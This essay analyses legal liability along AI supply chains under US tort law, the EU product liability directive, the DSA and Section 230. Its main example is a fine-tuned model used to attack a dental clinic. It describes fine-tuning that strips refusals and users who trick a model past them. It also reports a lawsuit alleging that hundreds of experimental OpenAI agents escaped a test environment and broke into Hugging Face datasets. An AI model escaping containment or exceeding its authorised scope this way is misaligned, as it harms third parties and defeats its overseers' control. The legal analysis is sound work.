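The American laws on frontier models would not compensate the dental clinic, so it would have to sue under tort law, the mostly judge-made state law on compensating people for wrongs other than breaches of contract. If the clinic sues A, A will probably argue that B's fine-tuning or the subscriber's crime was the real cause of the loss. The strength of this argument depends on what happened after A published the model.

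B might have removed safeguards, as in the original story, where A's model could already write a break-in program but refused to until B fine-tuned it. B might instead have added a dangerous ability, by taking a model that could not write a working attack and training it on a collection of real attacks. Or B might have played no part, if D runs A's original model and the subscriber gets past its refusals with a trick that already worked when A published the weights.

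### But-for cause, proximate cause and foreseeable misuse

The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, illustrates negligence with an invented company that makes navigation software for self-driving cars. The company skips several recommended safety tests to save money. A car using the software then reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up when it should stop, and badly injures a pedestrian. The company owed the public a duty of care and breached it by skipping the tests. Its carelessness is the actual cause of the injury because the accident would not have happened without the defective software. It is also a "proximate" cause, meaning one close enough for liability, because navigation software has to handle road closures and the harm was therefore foreseeable.

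The clinic has to show what would have happened if A had been careful, not what would have happened without A's model. If the subscriber used an old trick, the clinic can argue that proper testing would have found it and A would have fixed it. If B removed the refusals, extra refusal training by A might not have survived B's fine-tuning, so the clinic may have to argue that A should never have published the weights. If B added the ability to attack computers, it is hard to name any precaution, other than withholding the weights, that would have helped.

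A can also argue that the subscriber would have used some other model. California courts ask whether the defendant's carelessness was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which usually leads to the same result as the but-for test. The argument is therefore an obstacle for the clinic. But if courts accepted it readily, any supplier with many competitors could avoid liability by arguing that the user would have used a competitor's model.

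Proximate cause depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, so the clinic need not show that A expected an attack on a dentist. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that an AI agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so a defendant can't use it to deny that the harm was foreseeable.

A deliberate crime might still be a superseding cause, meaning a later act that relieves A of liability for the loss its carelessness helped cause. But the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, says that a crime does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of such a crime is what made its conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves its guests' doors unlocked can still be liable if a thief steals from their rooms.

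If the flaw was already in A's model, the subscriber's crime is a weak excuse for A, because A's refusal training shows that it expected such requests. A's excuse is not much stronger if B removed the refusals, because developers know that even innocent fine-tuning can do this. A's position is much stronger if B added the ability to attack computers. Publishing a model that can't attack computers is not careless just because somebody could train it to do harm, since that is true of nearly every general model.

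The clinic faces another difficulty, unrelated to B. American courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial loss. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost income because of a gas leak but had suffered no injury or property damage. To avoid this rule, the clinic would have to persuade a court that its patient files were property.

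### When somebody alters the product

The clinic could also sue A under product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective when it left the maker. Courts have dealt with removed safeguards for decades, mostly on factory machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a teenage worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the maker was not liable for the design, even though it may well have expected the change, because the employer had substantially modified a machine that was safe when sold.

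New York has since limited this defence. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a grocery shop had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and the court said a maker could still be liable for failing to warn users that removing a guard is dangerous. *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986) involved a forklift with a detachable overhead guard. The court allowed a design claim where the maker had deliberately built the product to be usable without the safety feature. The clinic would argue that published weights are like the forklift, since one reason for publishing them is to let people change them.

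California is stricter with makers. Under its standard jury instruction, a modification is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it.

A could also rely on the component parts doctrine, which generally protects suppliers whose parts aren't defective and who take no part in assembling the final product. The table applies these rules to A, assuming that A had no dealings with B or D.

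| Rule | B removes safeguards | B adds a dangerous ability | User exploits an existing flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification, New York | Protects A, unless the court compares the weights to the forklift | Protects A | No help, as nobody altered the model |
| Modification, California | Little help, as fine-tuning commonly weakens refusals | A may not need it, as its model had no obvious defect | No help |
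| Duty to warn | A should probably have warned B | Little for A to warn about | A should have warned D if it knew, or should have known, of the trick |
| Component parts | Protects A, unless fragile refusals are themselves a defect | Protects A | No help, as the part was defective |

If B removes safeguards, the outcome therefore depends heavily on where the clinic sues. A warning on the download page might be A's cheapest protection in New York, but it would not stop people who remove refusals on purpose.

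All this assumes that a model is a product, which American courts have not settled. Strict product liability also generally applies only to those who supply products as a business, so B, who gave its version away as a hobby, would probably face only a negligence claim.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

American courts have said little about companies that supply the technology behind someone else's AI product. The best-known ruling comes from a lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate people. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

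The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) had to decide whether the case could go ahead if Garcia's allegations were true. She alleged that Character.AI's founders had developed a conversational model called LaMDA while working at Google. In 2021 Google refused to let them release it, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to keep working on the technology. They left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was invented and first built at Google. From 2023, Google also supplied the chips that ran the model, in return for a loan note it could convert into shares.

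Google argued that it had not made or distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services was not aiding and abetting. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the claims against it proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that she relied on allegations that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had provided infrastructure essential to building and running it. If so, Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app and could be liable as a component maker. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and denied making any component of the app.

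Google's position was unusual because, as Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Character.AI started inside Google, became separate, and then partly returned when Google licensed its technology and hired its key engineers. A has no such history with B or D. The clinic could use *Garcia* against A if A's engineers had helped D install the model, but not if A had only put the weights online.

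That gives suppliers a reason to help their customers less, because those that help most closely take on the most liability, even though their help may make the product safer. Similarly, Google's refusal to release LaMDA was a precaution at the time, but it later became part of Garcia's account of what Google knew.

The Florida ruling also differs from the English ruling on Stable Diffusion, which held that Stability AI was not directly liable for the downloads even though it helped with the project. Judge Conway needed only a plausible claim of substantial participation, while the English judge had heard the evidence and applied narrower statutes.

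No court will now test Garcia's allegations unless somebody revives the case. A filing of 7 January 2026 showed that she had reached a settlement with Character Technologies, its founders and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants also settled four other cases. The agreement was "in principle" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen it (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The earlier ruling is therefore a trial judge's view of what a claimant may try to prove, and it leaves open whether Google's technology was a proximate cause of Setzer's death.

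In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, which sells software for screening applications, had acted as the employers' agent. Hilbert thinks agency law works well between a company and the AI system it deploys, but is unsure how it would extend to a company whose training choices shaped the system.

### *People of California v. OpenAI Foundation*

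In the clinic's case, A blames other people. A developer might also blame the model, if it acted in a way nobody had asked for. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over such an incident on 16 November 2026.

In July, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the repository Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 700. Hugging Face said the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and accessed five customer datasets. KQED notes that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company.

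The agents' own conduct is an obvious candidate for a superseding cause, but the complaint's second paragraph dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and unpredictable, removed safeguards for its experiments, and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. If the state can prove this, the causal chain runs through decisions by OpenAI's staff, and the agents' choices are the danger that made those decisions careless.

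*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's public reply, which does not argue that the agents broke the chain of causation. The company says it has published a technical report, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also complains that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That complaint could weaken its legal defence, because a problem that every laboratory knows about is foreseeable.

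A private lawsuit from the same month describes the incident quite differently but reaches a similar conclusion. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. It stresses that the companies' agents acted without human intervention, for example in sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. But it also alleges that the companies know they cannot reliably control these systems. If they did know this, they would have difficulty arguing that a loss of control was unforeseeable.

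Neither lawsuit is an ordinary claim for compensation. Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state wants court orders, a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, repayment of improperly obtained money and the surrender of any profits from the violations. A court could find OpenAI's statements misleading without deciding what caused the attack.

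The state's other claim, public nuisance, covers interference with rights that the public shares, and causation matters more here. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court made former lead paint manufacturers pay to clean up old houses because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was harmful, even though they had lost control of it decades earlier. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because the company did not control the drugs after selling them. Oklahoma's rule would be much better for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because it has little control over them afterwards.

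OpenAI can't benefit much from that difference because it trained the models, ran them and designed the test. For the same reason, courts may not learn from the California case how to treat a developer whose model someone else has changed. Florida's suit over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, might be more informative about causation because it pleads negligence and strict liability as well as nuisance (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)).

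### What AB 316 forbids

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 316*, 2025). They may still present any other defence, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies.

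According to the California Assembly, nobody had tested the defence the law forbids in court, so the law was mostly preventive. A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for what it told a customer.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that AB 316 would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The text doesn't support this, since it expressly lets defendants argue foreseeability and the fault of others. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition narrow. It will still be hard to apply, because a company could use much the same evidence to argue that the model acted by itself, which is forbidden, as to argue that nobody could have predicted what the model would do, which is allowed.

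OpenAI might also say that AB 316 does not apply to Bonta's lawsuit, because the law requires the AI to have harmed "the plaintiff", but the agents attacked Hugging Face. The state could answer that a public nuisance harms the public, which is the plaintiff.

In the clinic's case, AB 316 covers A, B and D but hardly affects A's main defence, because A would be blaming B and the subscriber rather than the model. The law matters more for B, who might otherwise argue that the model had lost its refusals autonomously. B could still argue that a reasonable hobbyist would not have foreseen this change.

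If more than one of the firms is at fault, a California jury gives each a percentage. Since 1986, each defendant has paid only its own share of damages for pain and suffering, but defendants remain jointly liable for economic losses such as lost income. The Assembly's analysis, which suggests that the victim recovers less from each defendant, is therefore only partly right. If the clinic overcame the rule against purely financial claims, and a jury put 10% of the fault on A and the rest on B and the subscriber, the clinic could still collect the whole sum from A. Whether A is still legally a cause of the harm therefore matters much more than its percentage of fault.

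The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, addresses modification more directly. It would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. A deployer would be liable as if it were a developer if it caused the harm by substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it contrary to its intended purpose. D did neither, because it ran B's version unchanged. The rule would discourage hosts from modifying models, even to make them safer, unless courts interpret "substantial" with some care.

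### Should fine-tuning carry its own liability?

The doctrines so far concern whether a later party's act ends the original developer's liability. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, focuses instead on the later party's own liability. Zhang objects that existing liability rules treat fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model, although it can change what the model does, how risky it is and which settings it suits. Zhang calls this "capability reconfiguration" and argues that whoever does it should be separately liable, based on their ability to control the change.

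The fine-tuner would owe a duty of care throughout the process and be responsible for its training data. It would also have to disclose risks and keep records. It would be liable for new capabilities that were objectively foreseeable, meaning those a competent fine-tuner would have expected, so never having thought about refusals would not excuse B.

This proposal fits very well when B adds a dangerous ability, because B chose the attack programs and A had no say. It fits less well when B's harmless exercises remove safeguards, because the harm then comes from B's training together with an ability that A put there and protected weakly. Zhang lists "capability spillover" and "liability fragmentation" among the typical risks of fine-tuning, so the proposal is clearly meant to cover such cases. But if B's liability replaced A's, the clinic would be left with two programmers who can't pay, so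 it would be better off if B's liability were added to A's.

Zhang sees the EU AI Act's rules on substantial modification as a move in this direction. For general-purpose models, though, the European Commission's one-third threshold excludes nearly everyone who fine-tunes with little compute, including B.

Any such rule needs evidence about which training step produced the behaviour. Hilbert lists the difficulty of proving fault inside an opaque model as a gap in existing law. Comparing A's version with B's shows what B's fine-tuning changed, but not how much A's earlier choices contributed. To measure that, an expert would need a version of A's model trained differently. Suppose the expert has one, trained without any attack code, and counts how many of 100 harmful requests each version fulfils.

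| | Without B's fine-tuning | With B's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A trains on ordinary data | 2 | 80 |
| A leaves out attack code | 1 | 5 |

Without B's fine-tuning, there would have been 2 harmful answers instead of 80, so B seems responsible for 78. If A had left out the attack code, there would have been 5, so A seems responsible for 75. These add up to 153, which is more than the 80 harmful answers. Both firms pass the but-for test for nearly all of the harm, and the test can't divide it between them.

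A method from game theory, the Shapley value, averages each party's effect over the two possible orders in which their choices could be added:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2-1)+(80-5)\big] = 38, \qquad B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(5-1)+(80-2)\big] = 41.$$

These add up to 79, the whole increase from the safest version to the actual one. But they measure only effects, and a jury would also consider that A knew far more about the danger than B did.

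The bottom row of the table is the larger problem, because somebody would have to train A's model again from scratch. For a frontier model, that could cost more than $100 million, far more than the clinic lost. An expert could train small models instead, as *Deep Ignorance* did, but A would dispute whether they behave like the large one. Zhang's requirement to keep records would at least give the court B's exercises and any test results. The clinic would need similar records from A, and these are likely to be more useful because A made most of the choices that the expert can't afford to repeat.

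## Who is liable under the EU's new product liability rules?

American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, but EU legislation now does. From 9 December 2026, EU product liability covers software, including AI, and a victim need not prove that anyone was careless. The new rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. Member states must pass national laws that match the directive, and in most respects those laws can be neither stricter nor more lenient.

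The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026.) A model published by that date stays under the old rules. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one, so a version that a company fine-tunes and sells in 2027 could come under the new rules even if the original model does not.

### Which harms count

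The dental clinic would get nothing under these rules, because only human beings can claim. They can claim only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work doesn't count, nor do data used for work, such as patient files. Lost income counts only if it results from one of the listed harms. These limits mean that a dentist who personally owned the clinic would also get nothing. The clinic or the dentist could still sue under a member state's other laws.

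ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the directive to companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. They will be liable if an agent injures someone, even if they weren't at fault, but not if it loses the customer's money. JPMorgan already leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive doesn't change that.

Suppose the attack also hurts one of the clinic's patients. The lost files held the only record of her allergy to penicillin. The dentist prescribes it, and she spends a week in hospital. She can claim for her injury and lost wages, and for her pain if national law allows it. No contract or licence can limit what a liable company owes her, and national law can't cap the amount.

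### Software, weights and the people she can sue

According to the preamble to the European Union's adopted *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or the customer uses it over the internet, and a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. However, information and "the mere source code of software" are not products.

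It seems weak to argue, as A might, that a file of weights is only information because it does nothing until somebody loads it into a program. The preamble justifies covering software partly because software can cause damage when it runs, and so can weights. Even if a court agreed with A, the weights could still be a component of D's service, because a component can be any item, "tangible or intangible".

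The directive covers many of the companies in a supply chain, though not all on the same terms.

| Who | When the injured person can claim |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, meaning anyone who develops the product, has someone else develop it, or presents it under their own name | If the product is defective |
| Manufacturer of a component | If the component made the product defective, and the product's manufacturer added it or agreed to its addition |
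| Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially | If the modification was outside the original manufacturer's control |
| Importer, or the manufacturer's authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Distributor | If no liable party in the EU can be found, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month |
| Online platform where consumers buy from traders | As for a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, was the supplier |

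A company that pays for a university's model could count as a manufacturer, because the definition covers anyone who has a product developed and anyone who allows others to put that person's name or trademark on it. A funder that let the university release a model under the funder's brand might therefore be a manufacturer, even if the university uploaded the files. But a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it did not place the product on the market, so the court would still have to decide who released the model, as in the Getty case.

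### "Manufacturer's control"

Control matters mainly because it determines how long a manufacturer remains responsible. Normally, a manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. It loses this defence if the cause was within its control and the defect comes from software, a connected digital service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification.

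Under the directive, a manufacturer has "manufacturer's control" if it adds a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or if it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply updates, directly or through another company. The preamble gives the example of a television sold as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company's website. If the app is defective, the television's manufacturer is liable alongside the app's manufacturer, even though the defect arose after the sale.

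A developer that hosts its own model can update it at any time, so it stays in control for as long as it offers the service. The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time therefore depends on what was known up to the end of that control, so the developer has to keep up with newly discovered ways around its safeguards.

Control is harder to judge once a developer has published the weights. The definition requires only the ability to supply an update, and A can still publish a corrected version. On that reading, A would still have control of a model it published years ago. But the preamble excludes liability where installing an update is beyond the manufacturer's control, so A could protect itself by publishing a fix for a known flaw, even if nobody installed it.

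A bigger problem for A is that its licence allows anyone to modify the model. On a literal reading, A has authorised B's fine-tuning, which is therefore within A's control. A could then no longer avoid liability by blaming B. B would not be liable as a modifier, because that rule covers only modifications outside the manufacturer's control. The same reasoning would make A responsible for a stranger who trained A's model on a collection of real attacks.

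A court could avoid this result by requiring the manufacturer's consent to the particular modification. The preamble gives this some support, since it says that a manufacturer does not consent to adding a component merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. But that passage concerns components rather than modifications, and an open licence expressly permits modification. The EU's Court of Justice will probably have to decide. Until then, A could permit only fine-tuning that preserves the refusals. This might help A in court, but it would not have helped the patient, because B removed the refusals by accident.

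### Proving the defect and its effect

A party with control is liable only if the patient proves that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after release. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice on A's download page would probably help A less than it might in New York.

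These rules work well for accidents. If an AI agent deletes a family's photographs while tidying their computer, the agent clearly lacks the safety the family could expect. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm, so it could not use the agent's unpredictability as a defence.

The patient's case is harder because the model did what the subscriber wanted. D will argue that a product isn't defective just because criminals can use it. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, but the preamble's examples of misuse are lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children, and elsewhere it refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The patient can reply that the public expects a commercial AI service to refuse to write such a program, as A's original model usually did.

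If the patient proves a defect, the subscriber's crime won't reduce D's liability, because a company remains liable in full even when someone else also contributed to the harm. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security flaw in the product. This rule is more favourable to victims than the American rules on superseding causes. But D's subscriber used the product to attack someone else, rather than attacking the product itself. The patient would still have to persuade the court that the product was defective because it could be used this way, and her claim would probably depend on that.

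Several rules make her claim easier to prove. Once she has shown that it is plausible, the court can order D to disclose relevant evidence, and if D does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused her injury if defects of that kind typically cause such injuries.

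Another presumption, which may matter more for AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. She then need only show that a defect or a causal link is *likely*, and doesn't have to explain how the model works. The rule should also spare her the cost of having A's model retrained to measure A's contribution. A and D can rebut any of these presumptions, and they can better afford the experiments.

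If A had skipped a test that the AI Act requires, the presumption about safety rules might also relieve the patient of having to prove the defect. She would first have to persuade the court that the Act's duties for general-purpose models are product safety requirements, a question the directive leaves open. The argument would not work against B, whose fine-tuning was far too small to create such duties.

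### The exclusion for free and open-source software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course ...". The preamble describes free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, modify and redistribute. Supplying it for a price is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The rules normally do not cover non-profit organisations. Uploading software to an open repository does not count as placing it on the market unless the upload is part of a commercial activity.

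A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, and the volunteers who wrote it are not. The company chose to use the software and could have tested it. A victim can therefore usually sue someone if the software reached them through a business.

It is unclear how well the exclusion for open-source software fits AI models. Many developers publish weights without the training data or the code that produced them, and a court might decide that weights released this way are not open-source software. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers a company that gives its model away to attract customers for its other products. The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024), a related law on the security of digital products, treats open-source software as commercial only if its manufacturer makes money from it. But the preamble to the liability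 directive gives products supplied in a sponsorship campaign as an example of free products that are still commercial. A claimant would compare free weights to those products, while the company would cite the Cyber Resilience Act.

The exclusion introduces a benefit test at the start of the case. A can come within the directive by making money from the model, but the amount it earns does not affect how much it owes.

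### The patient's claim against A, B, C and D

First, suppose A is a university that publishes its model free under an open-source licence, and B gives away a fine-tuned version of that model. Then suppose A is a company that charges a licence fee, as in the original story. In both cases, D sells the service under its own name.

| Firm | If A is a university | If A is a company |
|---|---|---|
| A, base developer and releaser | Not liable | Liable if its model was already defective, or if B's change was within A's control and made it defective |
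| B, fine-tuner | Not liable, because it supplied nothing commercially | Not liable, for the same reason |
| C, repository | Probably not liable | Probably not liable, unless it counts as a distributor and does not name a liable party or its supplier in time |
| D, inference host | Liable if its service is defective | Liable if its service is defective, jointly with A if A is also liable |

If A is a university, D has to pay the whole sum. D cannot recover anything from A or B under the directive, because the right of recourse applies only against others who are liable under the same rules. If D is bankrupt, the patient gets nothing under the directive, although member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases. If the subscriber had downloaded B's version and run it at home, she would have had no claim under the directive against any of the four.

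If A is a company, she can also sue it as the manufacturer of a component in D's service. A will reply that its model refused such requests when it was published, and that B caused the defect later. She could answer that the refusals were defective from the start because a little harmless training removed them, or that A authorised B's change in its licence. A can also escape liability by proving that the fault lay in the design of D's service. That defence might succeed if the model came with a filter and D left it out.

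If A and D are both liable, their liability is joint and several, and they share the cost according to national law. If A is American, D may also be liable as its importer. A's authorised representative in the EU, if it has one, could be liable too.

If B sold its version, it would be liable as a modifier unless A's licence brought the change within A's control. B would have a defence if it could prove that the defect lay in a part of the product its modification did not affect. Because fine-tuning can change numbers throughout the model, B would struggle to identify such a part. If B were a small software firm, D could agree by contract not to seek recourse from it, but the patient could still sue B directly.

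### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The patient's rights also depend on where she sues, because a directive normally gives people no claims against companies until a member state has put it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done this, while twelve others had drafts. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, reports that Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October. It passed the law that month. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the law applies from 9 December and keeps the open-source exclusion.

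Other member states will miss the deadline. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

Some differences between national laws will remain after every EU country has implemented the new rules. Reed Smith notes that Finland will still exclude the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. This could matter a great deal for frontier models, because their developers often learn about a weakness only after release.

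In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, the kind the clinic would have to bring. It later withdrew the proposal. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that the directive would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation. The clinic would still have needed a fault-based claim under national law, but that claim would have been easier to prove.

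The European Parliament's internal market committee called the proposed AI Liability Directive premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It published the formal withdrawal notice on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

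Calls for legislation have since resumed, partly because AI agents caused harm during testing (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). If an experimental model escapes from a laboratory, as OpenAI's did in July, its developer may be able to prove that it never placed the model on the EU market or put it into service there. Proving this is a complete defence under the new product liability rules, even if the test was careless.

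In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

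## When is a host responsible for a model it did not make?

The EU's new product liability rules treat C and D differently, although both are commonly called hosts and neither trained the model. C, the repository, only stores files, while D, the inference host, runs the model for its subscribers.

### What each host can see and stop

A repository can examine a file before or after listing it, add a warning, limit who may download it, or delete it. It knows which account uploaded the file, what the description page says and how many people have downloaded it, and it can test the model by running it. It can't see what people do with the file after downloading it. C could therefore have discovered that B's version no longer refused harmful requests, but it could not have known about the subscriber's plan.

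An inference host can also screen requests and close accounts, but it cannot always tell from a request whether a crime is involved. Security firms ask for break-in programs to test computers with the owner's permission. D may be unable to tell these firms from the subscriber unless it checks who its customers are.

An inference host may also serve users through another company's site. In 2023, people could generate pictures on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, but another company, OctoML, received the prompts and produced the pictures. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, OctoML executives said that some of these pictures "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML at first kept Civitai as a customer and added measures against harmful images, then ended the relationship days after the press investigation, as Engadget's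 *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* reports. OctoML could stop producing pictures for all of Civitai's users at once, but it could not delete models from the site.

Some companies both store models and run them. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the non-profit AI Forensics, puts Hugging Face's holdings at more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million "Spaces", small apps that let visitors use a model in their web browser. Hugging Face only stored the copies of Stable Diffusion that people downloaded from the CompVis pages. When a visitor uses a Space, Hugging Face's computers may also run the model, although somebody else chose it and wrote the code around it.

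### Notice and removal under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 protects hosts, meaning companies that store information for their users. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided that it quickly removes or blocks the content once it finds out. In a claim for damages, it also loses this protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users store. Article 16 requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content. A report counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to see the illegality without detailed legal research.

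This suits a repository like C, which has no duty to look for B's file among millions of others. The clinic could report the file after the attack, but it would have trouble explaining what was illegal about it, because a programming model that refuses too few requests breaks no obvious law. C could reply that it now knows about the file but still doesn't know of anything unlawful in it.

The protection fits D poorly because D chose B's model and offered it on its own service, so it was not storing the model at a customer's request. D's computers also generated the break-in program. A Space is harder to classify because Hugging Face stores the creator's app and may also run it. A court could decide that Article 6 covers the storage but not the pictures the app produces.

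### Section 230 in the United States

American law gives hosts stronger protection, if Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 applies to them. Under that section, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Unlike in Europe, a complaint does not end this protection. The main exceptions are federal crimes and intellectual property.

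C has a good argument that B's weights are information from B, and that a claim against C for not deleting them treats C as their publisher. The clinic could answer that a model is a working product rather than information. American courts have not settled that question in product liability either.

D's position is much more doubtful. A service loses the protection for information that it created or developed, even in part. The subscriber typed only a request, and D's computers produced the program, though D could argue that B's weights and the request determined the output. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, has said that it does not cover generative AI, but courts need not follow a legislator's later opinion. The clinic might also avoid Section 230 by suing over D's own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed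 how fast the user was travelling, because their claim did not depend on anything another user had posted. The clinic could similarly complain that D built a service without any screening.

Even if Section 230 doesn't protect D, the clinic still has to show that D did something wrong. It could argue that D was negligent, if D owed it a duty of care, or that D knowingly helped the subscriber.

### *Cox v. Sony*

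In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court made that second kind of argument much harder to win in copyright cases, which Section 230 does not cover. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices that somebody had used particular connections to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, which it said ended 98% of the infringement that the notices identified. But it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

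All nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended customers to use the service to infringe. A claimant can prove this intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Showing that the provider knew about the infringement and did too little to stop it is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, thinks the majority seems to have abandoned an older test, under which knowledge and a material contribution were enough.

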